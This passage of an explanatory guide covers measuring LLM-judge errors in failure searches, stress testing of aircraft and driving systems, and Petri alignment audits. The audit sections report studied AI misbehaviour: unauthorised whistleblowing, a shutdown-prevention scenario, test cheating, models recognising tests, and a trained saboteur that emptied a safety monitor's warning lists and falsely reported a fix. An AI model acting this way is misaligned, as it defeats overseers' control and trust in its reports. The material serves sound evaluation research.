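5. Calculate the precision for each stage, with an interval, and weight the stages by size when combining them.

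Here is an invented search of 10,000 tests with 1,000 recorded failures:

| Stage | Recorded failures | Checked | Genuine | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Middle | 300 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Late | 500 | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19–44% |

Someone who checked only early results would think that 80% of the recorded failures were genuine. Pooling the 150 labels gives 57%, which is still too high because half of the recorded failures came from the late stage but only a third of the labels did. Weighting each stage by its share of the recorded failures gives 49%.

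The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual margin of error for small samples and extreme percentages. If a share p of n checked results is genuine, the ends of the interval are

( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p × (1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95%. This assumes that the results are independent. Fifty variants of one leap-year question tell the tester little more than one does, so the sample should cover as many unrelated questions as possible.

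The 9,000 passes may also include genuine failures. If people check 100 of them at random and find two, the judge has missed about 180 in total, though the interval runs from about 50 to 630. A judge may miss failures because its written standard doesn't cover them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that handle customer transactions and found that the judge's standard had no category for 15 of 30 confirmed types of defect.

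*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used a small version of this procedure. For each judge, people labelled four recorded failures, three passes and three borderline cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the full set. They say ten cases per judge are enough to detect a badly miscalibrated judge, but too few to put a tight limit on its error rate.

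The sample has to be random, because files often have a hidden order. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that five of the seven genuine cases in one sample fell in its first 22 rows, which made those rows unrepresentative.

The people who label the results need testing as well. In *One note in three* (2026), a physician checked mistakes that a panel of judges had found in AI-written medical notes, and accepted 20 of 21 as genuine (95%, with an interval from 77% to 99%). But the researchers had mixed in nine candidates that the panel had rejected, and the physician accepted all nine too. So the panel was stricter than the physician, and the 95% figure doesn't show that the panel could tell real mistakes from false ones.

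### Harmless controls

Checking search results shows how often the judge was wrong about them. A control tests the judge on a case with a known right verdict. Usami and colleagues gave judges two identical answers and asked which was better. Any preference is an error. They call this error dark current, after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark.

In their main experiment, two judges saw 102 such pairs under each of two sets of instructions, and neither ever stated a preference. But zero errors in 102 trials shows only that the error rate is below 2.9%, with 95% confidence. In a search of 10,000 acceptable answers, a rate just below that could produce almost 290 artifacts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 controls without an error.

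A judge could pass the test on identical pairs by calling every pair a tie, so Usami and colleagues also tested whether the judges could pick the better of two different answers. Stricter instructions made one judge call 67 of 204 such comparisons ties, up from one, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 59%. It called every identical pair a tie under both sets of instructions. The controls in a failure search therefore need to include known failures as well as acceptable answers.

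Controls should also resemble what the search produces. In a larger test of another judge, again with strict instructions, the judge made no errors on 485 identical pairs. It chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons overall, but in only 38% of those about following precise instructions. A search that concentrated on such instructions would rely on the judge where it was weakest.

To test a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, the tester can take questions from the late stages of the search and pair them with verified answers. For example, if the question asks for the number of days from 1 February to 1 March 1900 and the answer given is 28, the judge should record no failure. If it records one, the tester has found the faulty reference.

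The tester can also run the whole search against a target that is always right. For arithmetic and calendar questions, the target could be a short program that calculates the answers. Every recorded failure is then an artifact, and the run shows how many the search can find when it follows the judge's scores. Because the searcher adapts to the target's answers, it may find different artifacts in the real chatbot, so this run can't replace the check on the real results.

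## Confirming candidates and reporting what was found

A precision of 49% means that about half of a search's recorded failures are genuine, but the tester can't tell from that figure which ones they are. The tester therefore has to treat each recorded failure as a candidate and check it before reporting it.

### Four checks, cheapest first

Each of these checks removes a different kind of mistake:

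1. Run the target again on the same input. This removes one-off faults, such as a dropped connection that cut off the reply.
2. Score the result with an evaluator that the search never used. This removes mistakes peculiar to the original judge.
3. Have a person compare the result with the written definition of failure. This removes wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and unrealistic tests.
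4. Change one detail of the input at a time. This removes wrong explanations of a real failure.

Rerunning is routine when testing self-driving software, where the same test can pass once and fail the next time. *SensoDat* (2024), which presents a dataset of simulated driving tests, warns that this instability doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the system, because the test code alone can cause it.

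The target's replies also vary, so a failure that doesn't recur isn't always an artifact. If the target gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, all five of five reruns will be correct 59% of the time, and it takes 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. When the definition counts a single bad reply as a failure, the saved reply is enough to confirm it, and the reruns show how often the input produces a bad reply. The tester should leave the original reply out of that rate, because the search selected it for being bad.

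Reruns can't detect a wrong reference, such as the one that gives February 1900 29 days.

The new evaluator should therefore work differently from the original judge, and it shouldn't see the original verdict or reference answer. For date questions, it could be a few lines of calendar code. For an essay, it could be another company's model that first writes its own answer. Even an evaluator that is no more accurate overall than the original judge can help, because the search looks for whatever that judge scores highly, including its mistakes. But the new evaluator will make mistakes too, so a person should look at some of the candidates it rejects.

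Changing one detail at a time is useful even when the failure is certainly real. Suppose the chatbot often gets this question wrong: "A shop sells 3,170 chairs at €486 each. How much does it take in?" The tester tries three variants, with ten replies to each (the results are invented):

| Change to the question | Wrong answers in 10 replies |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Tables instead of chairs | 8 |
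| Only the multiplication, without the shop | 7 |
| 3170 written without the comma | 1 |

The chatbot probably reads the comma as a decimal point, which is how many European countries use it. It fails on this question, but a report that it is bad at long multiplication would be wrong. Ten replies are enough to show the effect of the comma, but far too few to show whether removing the shop makes any difference.

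### Sixty candidates

Suppose a search returns 60 candidates, of which 15 are genuine failures. The tester rescores them with a new model that keeps 90% of the genuine failures and 10% of the false candidates. On average, 13.5 genuine and 4.5 false candidates remain, so precision rises from 25% to 75%.

A human reviewer then checks the remaining candidates, also keeping 90% of the genuine failures. This check helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the model. A reviewer who looks up the answers independently might keep 10% of the remaining false candidates, while one who works from the same faulty references as the model might keep 60%.

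| Stage | Genuine | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the search | 15 | 45 | 25% |
| After rescoring | 13.5 | 4.5 | 75% |
| After an independent reviewer | 12.15 | 0.45 | 96% |
| After a reviewer who shares the model's errors | 12.15 | 2.7 | 82% |

The calculation is simpler in odds. The candidates start at one genuine failure to three false ones. A check multiplies these odds by the share of genuine failures it keeps, divided by the share of false ones it keeps. The model's check multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which gives 3 to 1. A second check by the independent reviewer multiplies them by 9 again, giving 27 to 1. If the reviewer who shares the model's errors does the second check instead, it multiplies them by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, giving 4.5 to 1.

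Both reviewers agree with the model on most of what it kept, so the tester can't tell them apart by their rate of agreement. Nor are the checks free. Each one here loses a tenth of the genuine failures, and after two of them about three of the original 15 are gone. Adding more checks of the same kind would mostly lose more genuine failures.

### Stress testing aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers faced this problem before it arose with language models. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes tests on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The researchers defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A Monte Carlo tree search then controlled the random events in a simulator, such as the pilots' turns and climbs, to try to cause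 such a near-collision.

Almost any aircraft will fail this test if another one swerves into it, so the search looked for the most likely path to a failure. At each step it added the logarithm of the event's probability to the score, which has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. It also subtracted points if the aircraft missed each other by a wide margin. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation with the same computing time found none.

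Lee and colleagues then examined the near-collisions by hand. Some involved a pilot suddenly flying towards the other aircraft. Real pilots would get an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out, so these cases are even less likely in reality than in the simulation. More seriously, in some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and instructions to climb at the same rate, so they got no further apart vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

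Lee and colleagues also changed only the collision avoidance system, running the same encounters with ACAS X and with its predecessor, TCAS, to find cases where only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision, from ten starting situations. When it looked for paths on which only TCAS had one, it found 39, from 22 starting situations. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because once the two systems give different advice, the simulated pilots may also face different random events. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to language models.

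### From a cheap simulator to a faithful one

A realistic driving simulator is slow, so engineers often search in a simpler one and then try to reproduce the failures they find in the realistic one. This is much like searching with a fast judge and confirming with a more thorough one.

An exact replay can miss a real failure because small differences between the simulators add up. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead start the realistic simulator just before the crash and search for a crash from there. They then move the starting point earlier and repeat. If they move it back five times in a row without finding a crash, they reject the candidate as an error of the simple simulator.

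In one test, a car approached a pedestrian at a crossing, and the realistic simulator included a detailed model of the car's sensors. A direct search in the realistic simulator took 135,000 steps to find a crash. When the search started from a crash already found in the simple simulator, which had taken 100,000 steps, it needed only 6,330 steps in the realistic one. However, the final crash may differ from the original candidate. A tester who adjusts a question until the target fails again should report the adjusted question.

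The share of candidates that survive confirmation varies widely. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested lane-keeping software and counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in other simulators. Of the failures found by searching in one simulator, 47% were valid. Combining the results of two separate searches raised this to 65%, and running every test in two simulators during the search raised it to 70%. This standard rejects real failures that only one simulator is detailed enough to show.

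*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and realistic simulators on 592 driving scenarios. By its figures, only 6.5% of the simple simulator's failures recurred in the realistic one for one driving system, and 9.3% for the other. The paper's text contradicts these figures on whether the simple simulator's false failures outnumber the failures it misses. If the paper has swapped two of its measures, the shares would be 11% and 25%, still low.

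Confirming candidates can't make up for searching in the wrong places. In a scenario where another car cuts in, searching only in the simple simulator produced no confirmed failures in six runs averaging 612 tests each. Searching in the realistic one produced 129 per run from about 320 tests. SimFusion avoids this problem by predicting, for each scenario, whether the two simulators will agree, and using the realistic one when they might not. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the realistic simulator. It found only 17% to 22% more than choosing the simulator at random, so random choice also worked fairly well. A tester of language models could likewise use the careful evaluator on some results during the search, instead of only at the end.

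The simple simulator still misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in it and reran them in the realistic simulator, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test.

### Three different claims

A confirmed failure supports a narrower claim than people often take from it:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can fail in this way | One confirmed failure, with the exact input and model version |
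| It fails in this way on 2% of users' questions | A fresh random sample of users' questions |
| The search found no failures | A description of the search, and a measure of how well it finds known failures |

The aircraft tests show how much the first two claims can differ. The search found near-collisions in 18% of encounters, which measures how often the search succeeded. In nearly six million encounters simulated without a search, using a later prototype, the probability of a near-collision was about 0.017%. Koren and colleagues say that their method isn't meant to estimate the total probability of failure, and that starting from the simple simulator's crashes could lead to a serious underestimate.

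To estimate how often a failure occurs, the tester needs a new random sample of the questions users ask. Questions from the search can't be reused, because the search selected them for their high scores. The tester should also fix the sample size beforehand, since stopping as soon as a failure appears makes failures look too common.

### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

People can label a small random sample themselves. For a large one the tester will probably rely on a judge, and then the recorded failure rate needs correcting. As before, let π be the true failure rate, t the share of genuine failures that the judge catches and f its false-positive rate. The recorded rate r is

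r = π × t + (1 − π) × f

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = π × (t − f), so

π = (r − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for diagnostic tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the judge recorded 585 failures, with t at 90% and f at 5%. The formula gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%, the true rate.

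In practice the tester has to estimate t and f from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty. If the judge scores n answers, and people label m₁ genuine failures and m₀ acceptable answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately

( r(1 − r)/n + π² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ) / (t − f)²

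With 50 labelled failures and 200 labelled acceptable answers, the estimate of 1% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be from zero to about 4.6%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from f. If people ignored the judge and read 250 random answers, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts has made the estimate less precise.

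The judge is more useful when failures are common. At a true rate of 30%, the same labels give a standard error of 2.0 points with the judge and 2.9 without it. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a few answers of each kind first, then using the remaining labels where they shorten the interval most. For rare failures, that mostly means labelling acceptable answers.

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the sample. That probably won't hold if the labelled answers are late search results, so the labels should come from the random sample itself. Error rates can also differ between targets. Suppose model A fails on 10% of questions and model B on 8%, but the judge's false-positive rate is 5% for A and 10% for B. The judge records failures on 16.4% of B's answers. Correcting that figure with A's error rates gives 13.4%, which makes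 B look worse than A although it is better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. The study compared two models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, using the same correction for both. In biology, the worse of the two subjects, one comparison confidently ranked the models in the wrong order. One judge's t − f in biology was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Since the formula divides by t − f, a small value greatly magnifies any error. Fiedler recommends measuring t − f separately for each model before relying on a corrected comparison.

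A method called PPI++ is more stable with a weak judge. It starts from the failure rate in the human labels and adds

λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the labelled sample)

The method sets λ to reduce the variance. If the judge's verdicts carry little information, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human labels.

### Constrained likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. An answer with a human label falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

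| | Judge records a failure | Judge accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine failure | π × t | π × (1 − t) |
| Acceptable answer | (1 − π) × f | (1 − π) × (1 − f) |

When an answer has only a judge's verdict, the probability of a recorded failure is the sum of the first column. The method finds the values of π, t and f that make all the observed counts most probable. It keeps t and f within ranges based on the human labels, so that a few unlucky labels can't push them to implausible values. By default, these are fairly narrow 75% ranges.

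In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when human labels were scarce. These improvements are useful, but they don't make a bad judge reliable.

If a range excludes the judge's real error rate, the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case, in which the tester fixes t and f at slightly wrong values, and proved that more data doesn't remove the bias. An error in f biases the estimate (1 − π)/π times as much as an equal error in t, or 99 times as much when the failure rate π is 1%.

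### Correcting the highest score

Reports often single out the worst result, such as the category with the highest failure rate. Even with a perfect judge, that reported rate tends to overstate the true rate because of the optimizer's curse. Two papers from 2026 correct for this in different ways.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze the shortlist once the search ends, so no candidate can be added or changed. They then repeatedly split a set of new questions into two parts, using one to choose a candidate and the other to score it. The average score across splits estimates how well the whole selection procedure does on new questions.

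In their main experiments, however, the procedure weights each candidate in proportion to the exponential of its score instead of choosing a single winner. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the result is close to an average over the shortlist. A candidate with a score of 0.8, for example, gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 0.7. A tester who wants the failure rate of the worst category should pick that category on one set of questions and measure its rate on another.

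The leaderboard study by Xu and colleagues corrects the top score without new questions. From N tasks, the method repeatedly draws a smaller number m at random, with replacement, and ranks the models again. Each time, it notes how far the winner's score in the draw exceeds that model's score on all N tasks. The correction is

√(m/N) × average excess

The square root adjusts for the greater noise in the smaller draws. This method gives the 0.9-point correction for SWE-bench Verified, where m is 268. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also tested the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

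This method assumes a fixed set of models and independently drawn tasks. It would suit a comparison of several chatbots on the same random questions. In a failure search, earlier results determine the later questions, so testing a frozen shortlist on new questions is safer.

### When nothing turns up

If none of n independent random tests fails, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for the failure rate is about 3/n. A failure rate of p produces no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the limit. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who hadn't yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

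Zero failures in 300 random tests puts the rate below about 1%, and zero in 3,000 puts it below about 0.1%. These limits assume that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit after 300 tests rises to about 1.7%. A rate below 1% could still include a serious failure that happens once in 10,000 questions.

Zero failures in 300 search steps gives no such limit, because the steps aren't independent draws from users' questions. Suppose the chatbot fails on 5% of all questions, and every failure is about calendar dates. If early scores lead the search to use all 300 tests on variants of long multiplication, it will find no failures. The chance of finding none in 300 random tests would be about one in five million.

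Software testers have the same difficulty with programs that use earlier results to generate new test inputs. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls it adaptive bias and proposes a correction from ecology, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by the probability that the survey would have included it. The correction requires knowing those probabilities, and they are unknown when a language model freely invents its next question. More recently, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues wrote that adaptive bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program such tests can reach.

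An unsuccessful search can still be informative if the tester knows how often the search finds failures that exist. The tester can estimate this by planting known failures in a copy of the target, for example by instructing it to give wrong answers about one kind of date, and counting how often the search finds them. Suppose the tester starts with a 50% belief that the real target has a weakness of this kind. If the search finds planted failures 80% of the time, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so the real chance of a weakness is probably higher than these calculations suggest.

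The aircraft search left the same uncertainty. It found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 encounters, and Lee and Mengshoel's team couldn't say whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A report on an unsuccessful search should therefore give more than the total number of tests. It should also give the target's version, the definition of failure, the number of tests in each region and the share of planted failures found.

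## Reading the results of an automated audit

Factual questions, such as how many days February 1900 had, can be checked against a reference answer, but there is none for whether a chatbot flattered a user too much or an agent misled the people it works for. An audit of such open-ended behaviour therefore relies on a written description of the failure, a conversation and a judge's reading of that conversation. The conversation can also introduce errors, because another model wrote much of it.

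Anthropic developed Petri for this kind of audit and has used it in the alignment assessment of each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5, to look for tendencies such as deception. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

### How an audit runs

Petri needs three models: an auditor, which is the searcher, a target and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process with a scenario about a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it:

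1. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. Here it tells the auditor to play the user and see whether the target will support irrational plans.
2. The auditor invents the details. It writes the target's standing instructions and an opening message, in which the user hasn't slept for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada.
3. The target replies, and the auditor writes the next message. If the target uses a tool, such as a file search, the auditor makes up the result.
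4. If the target pushes back, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The auditor remembers the abandoned branch, but the target doesn't.
5. When the auditor stops or runs out of turns, the judge reads the whole record, including the abandoned branches. It scores each kind of behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites the messages behind its scores.

By default, an audit has up to 30 turns and the judge scores 38 dimensions, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Most of the dimensions describe the target's behavior, such as unprompted sycophancy, but a few describe the quality of the audit.

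### From the first release to version 3

The first release, in October 2025, included results for 14 models on 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", because 111 seeds are too few to explore many unusual cases and current AI systems are limited as auditors. Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes it harder to compare precisely with other models.

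Some of the individual findings were more informative than the ranking. In several audits, the target discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company and reported it to outsiders without permission. When the researchers changed one part of the scenario at a time, targets reported less often if they had less autonomy, if the company's leaders weren't involved or if the wrongdoing was milder. But some targets also reported companies for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. A high score for whistleblowing therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise serious harm, because the model may just be following a familiar kind of story.

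Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181, and a realism filter. The filter is a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends back for rewriting any that look implausible. Anthropic ran every seed with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and had three judges from different developers score each transcript.

Two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every target, and three judges scored each of the resulting 362 conversations, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. A misleading scenario may mislead both auditors and all three judges, so the number of independent observations is closer to 181 than to 1,086.

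Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops AI evaluations, on 7 May 2026 (Clauday, *Anthropic Hands Petri to Meridian Labs*). Petri 3.0 separates the auditor and target in the software, so testers can modify either. It also works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with the instructions and tools it would have there.

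The realism filter is now off by default. When it is on, its default threshold is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which testers can change. Two audits with the same version of Petri may therefore differ a lot in realism.

### Branches without a backup rule

Rollback turns an audit into a small tree, where each new attempt from the same point is another branch. In the Nevada example, the auditor might try the original message, a gentler version and a request for help with a spontaneous road trip.

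Petri doesn't run a Monte Carlo tree search. Its auditor decides which branches look promising, without visit counts to show which ones it has neglected or a UCB rule for dividing turns between them. Petri also has no backup rule, because the judge scores nothing until the conversation is over.

This has one advantage over ProbeLLM, where each verdict affects the next question. Petri's judge can't steer the auditor towards the judge's mistakes during an audit. But the auditor can still misread a harmless reply as the start of a failure, and may then spend its remaining turns on that branch. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that a longer audit will settle on the worst behaviour, even by the judge's standards.

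Selection by score happens after the audit, when the results viewer puts the transcripts with the highest "concerning" scores first, according to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri* documentation. This helps a reader find real failures, but the top transcripts are also the most likely to include the judge's worst overestimates.

Testers also select the seeds. Anthropic advises trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and dropping seeds that are unlikely to reveal much. The seed library is therefore partly the result of an earlier search. Anthropic notes that absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios, so they are meaningful mainly for comparing models.

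Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups gave the auditor more branches by raising its limit from 30 turns to 235. This produced a median of eight or nine branches per audit, and they scored each one separately. The highest-scoring branch showed more concerning behaviour than an ordinary audit did. The scores alone can't show how much of the increase came from real failures and how much from the judge having more chances to make a mistake.

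### When the scenario is at fault

Because the auditor usually makes up the files, emails and tool results, it can contradict itself. For example, it might invent one document that says a payment was approved and another that says it wasn't. A target that repeats the first may look dishonest to a judge who has just read the second.

Petri has several scores for catching bad audits, which cover whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario, whether the conversation went in circles, how realistic the setup was and whether the target recognised a test. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends checking these before any of the others. They are useful warnings, but the same judge produces all the scores, so a judge that misinterprets the scenario may also not flag its flaws.

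Rollback can cause a subtler error, in which the judge scores the target on messages it never saw. In the Nevada example, Meridian Labs suggests that after a firm refusal the auditor might drop the detail about the savings and ask for help with a road trip. The sample judgment then gives the target 6 out of 10 for sycophancy because it helped "despite flags in the original user message". If the rollback removed that message, the target saw no flags in that branch and only helped someone plan a trip. The judge's copy of the transcript marks where the branches split, but the judge still has to track which messages the target saw in each one. A person checking the score should read the target's view of the branch, which Petri's viewer can display, as well as the judge's summary.

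Two runs of the same scenario are also hard to compare because the auditor makes up new surroundings each time, as *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out. Suppose a tester removes the leaders' involvement from the whistleblowing scenario and the score falls. The change may have caused the drop, or the auditor may have written less alarming emails in those runs. Averaging many runs helps if such differences are random, but using the same emails in every run is better.

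### When the target recognises a test

A target model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use, and the audit will then miss failures. These signs include an implausible user or inconsistent tool results, but they can also come from the task itself. For example, a scenario in which an agent has unusual powers and finds evidence of a crime can reasonably be taken for a test, however realistic the emails in it are.

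The changes in version 2.0 addressed the first kind of clue. For Claude models, the realism filter and rewritten seeds together reduced how often targets said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. This is a relative reduction, so a target that mentioned a test in 30% of audits would still do so in about 16%. Anthropic expected silent recognition to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

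Several models took less unprompted initiative when the audits were more realistic. The researchers found in the transcripts that opportunities to misbehave now came later, among ordinary material, and that some targets missed them, which probably explains the drop. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaved well or that it missed the opportunity, for example by never opening the incriminating file. A tester can tell these apart by counting the audits in which the target saw the opportunity.

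Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured realism with a judge instead of relying on what the target said. They showed the judge one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and asked which was the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, so 50% would mean that the judge was guessing.

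The first experiment used five scenarios in which the target had to fix a program but couldn't pass one of the tests without cheating. Ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system instructions, tool descriptions and code. The target, Sonnet 4.5, didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier results, but the experiment covered one model and 50 audits in each condition.

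The same materials did little for a more dramatic scenario, in which the target learned of its own shutdown and had a chance to prevent it:

| Version of the shutdown scenario | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original seed with real materials | Near 0% |
| Rewritten seed | 15.0% |
| Rewritten seed with real materials | 19.3% |

Here the model seems to have recognized the test from the story. But real conversations can look like tests too. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick those with harmful requests as the tests. A model that treats harmful requests as tests may do the same in ordinary use, so an audit result can be representative even when the model suspects a test.

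### Scoring by the worst moment

Petri's judge reads an entire transcript and scores dozens of dimensions in one pass. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that with a weaker judge, noise can hide real differences between targets. The researchers who tested longer audits compared judges' scores for test recognition with human annotations and changed Petri's judge to score one dimension at a time. The comparison covered only test recognition, so it provides little evidence of how well judges score deception or sycophancy.

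The scoring rule also affects how often an audit raises false alarms. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Petri to check whether new training methods had made models safer, and their judge scored each conversation by its worst behaviour. This makes sense for severe failures, because 29 safe replies don't make up for one that explains how to build a bomb. But it also makes false alarms more likely in longer conversations, because the judge could wrongly flag any of the replies.

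If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 30 replies is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. The chance depends heavily on the number of replies:

| Acceptable replies, scored by the worst | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 150 (the worst of five runs of 30) | 78% |

Such a judge would wrongly flag about 550 of 2,100 conversations with 30 replies each. The last row of the table applies if the tester repeats each scenario and keeps the highest score. Petri averages repeated runs by default, but testers can also take the maximum.

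These figures are only a rough guide, because a judge that reads the whole transcript doesn't make 30 independent decisions. If its errors all come from misunderstanding the scenario, it may wrongly flag every reply in one conversation and none in the next 99, which keeps the false-alarm rate per conversation at 1%. The tester can measure the real rate by giving the judge harmless conversations of the same length, not just single replies.

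Scoring many dimensions adds to the problem. If each of 38 scores has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly high, 32% of harmless transcripts will have at least one wrongly high score. A tester can avoid this by naming the dimension of interest beforehand.

Audit length also affects comparisons. Chen and colleagues ran their audits with one, three and five turns. By the calculation above, false alarms alone would be about five times as common in the five-turn audits as in the one-turn audits. Comparing two models at the same length, as they did, removes most of that effect.

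### Auditing models with known faults

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested three auditing agents on models in which they had implanted faults. One agent, which ran hundreds of probing conversations in parallel much as Petri does, found seven of ten implanted behaviours. The second tried to discover a model's hidden goal and succeeded in 13% of attempts, which rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings. The third built tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of its runs the tests could distinguish models that had the behaviour from models that didn't.

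Seven in ten is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read, so the result measures how much it found, not how often it was right.

A later test also included harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two versions without that training. To make the saboteurs, they instructed a model to cause damage, collected its answers, removed the instructions and the model's private reasoning, and trained the three versions on what was left. One saboteur learned from examples of blatant damage and the other two from subtler ones.

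Petri ran about 2,100 conversations from 700 seeds, with the settings Anthropic uses for its pre-release audits. Samuel Bowman, who reviews those audits, then had two hours to judge, without being told, which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Some of the evidence was blatant. When the auditor asked one saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, the saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

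On its own, the auditing agent found only the most destructive saboteur. For the other two, the judge nearly always described the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but the overall summary left it out and the average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

An average can hide a few severe failures. Suppose ten transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 and the rest average 2. The overall average is then 2.04. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of that average is about 0.03, so the increase is hard to distinguish from chance. Sorting the transcripts by score, however, puts those ten at the top. The same dilution makes mean backup bad at finding a single severe failure.

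The two benign models, like the three saboteurs, scored significantly worse than the released Sonnet 4.5. A tester who treated any such difference as evidence of sabotage would have wrongly flagged both benign models. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as the released model.

### How little five models can show

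Someone who classified the five models by tossing a coin would get them all right once in 32 attempts, so the result probably wasn't luck. It says far less about how often such an audit goes wrong:

| Result | Error rate it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| No saboteur missed out of three | Missing up to 63% of saboteurs |
| No benign model flagged out of two | Flagging up to 78% of benign models |

Both figures are upper ends of a 95% confidence range. To show that the audit flags fewer than 5% of benign models, the researchers would need to test about 59 of them without a false alarm, and the result would still apply only to one reviewer and one kind of model.

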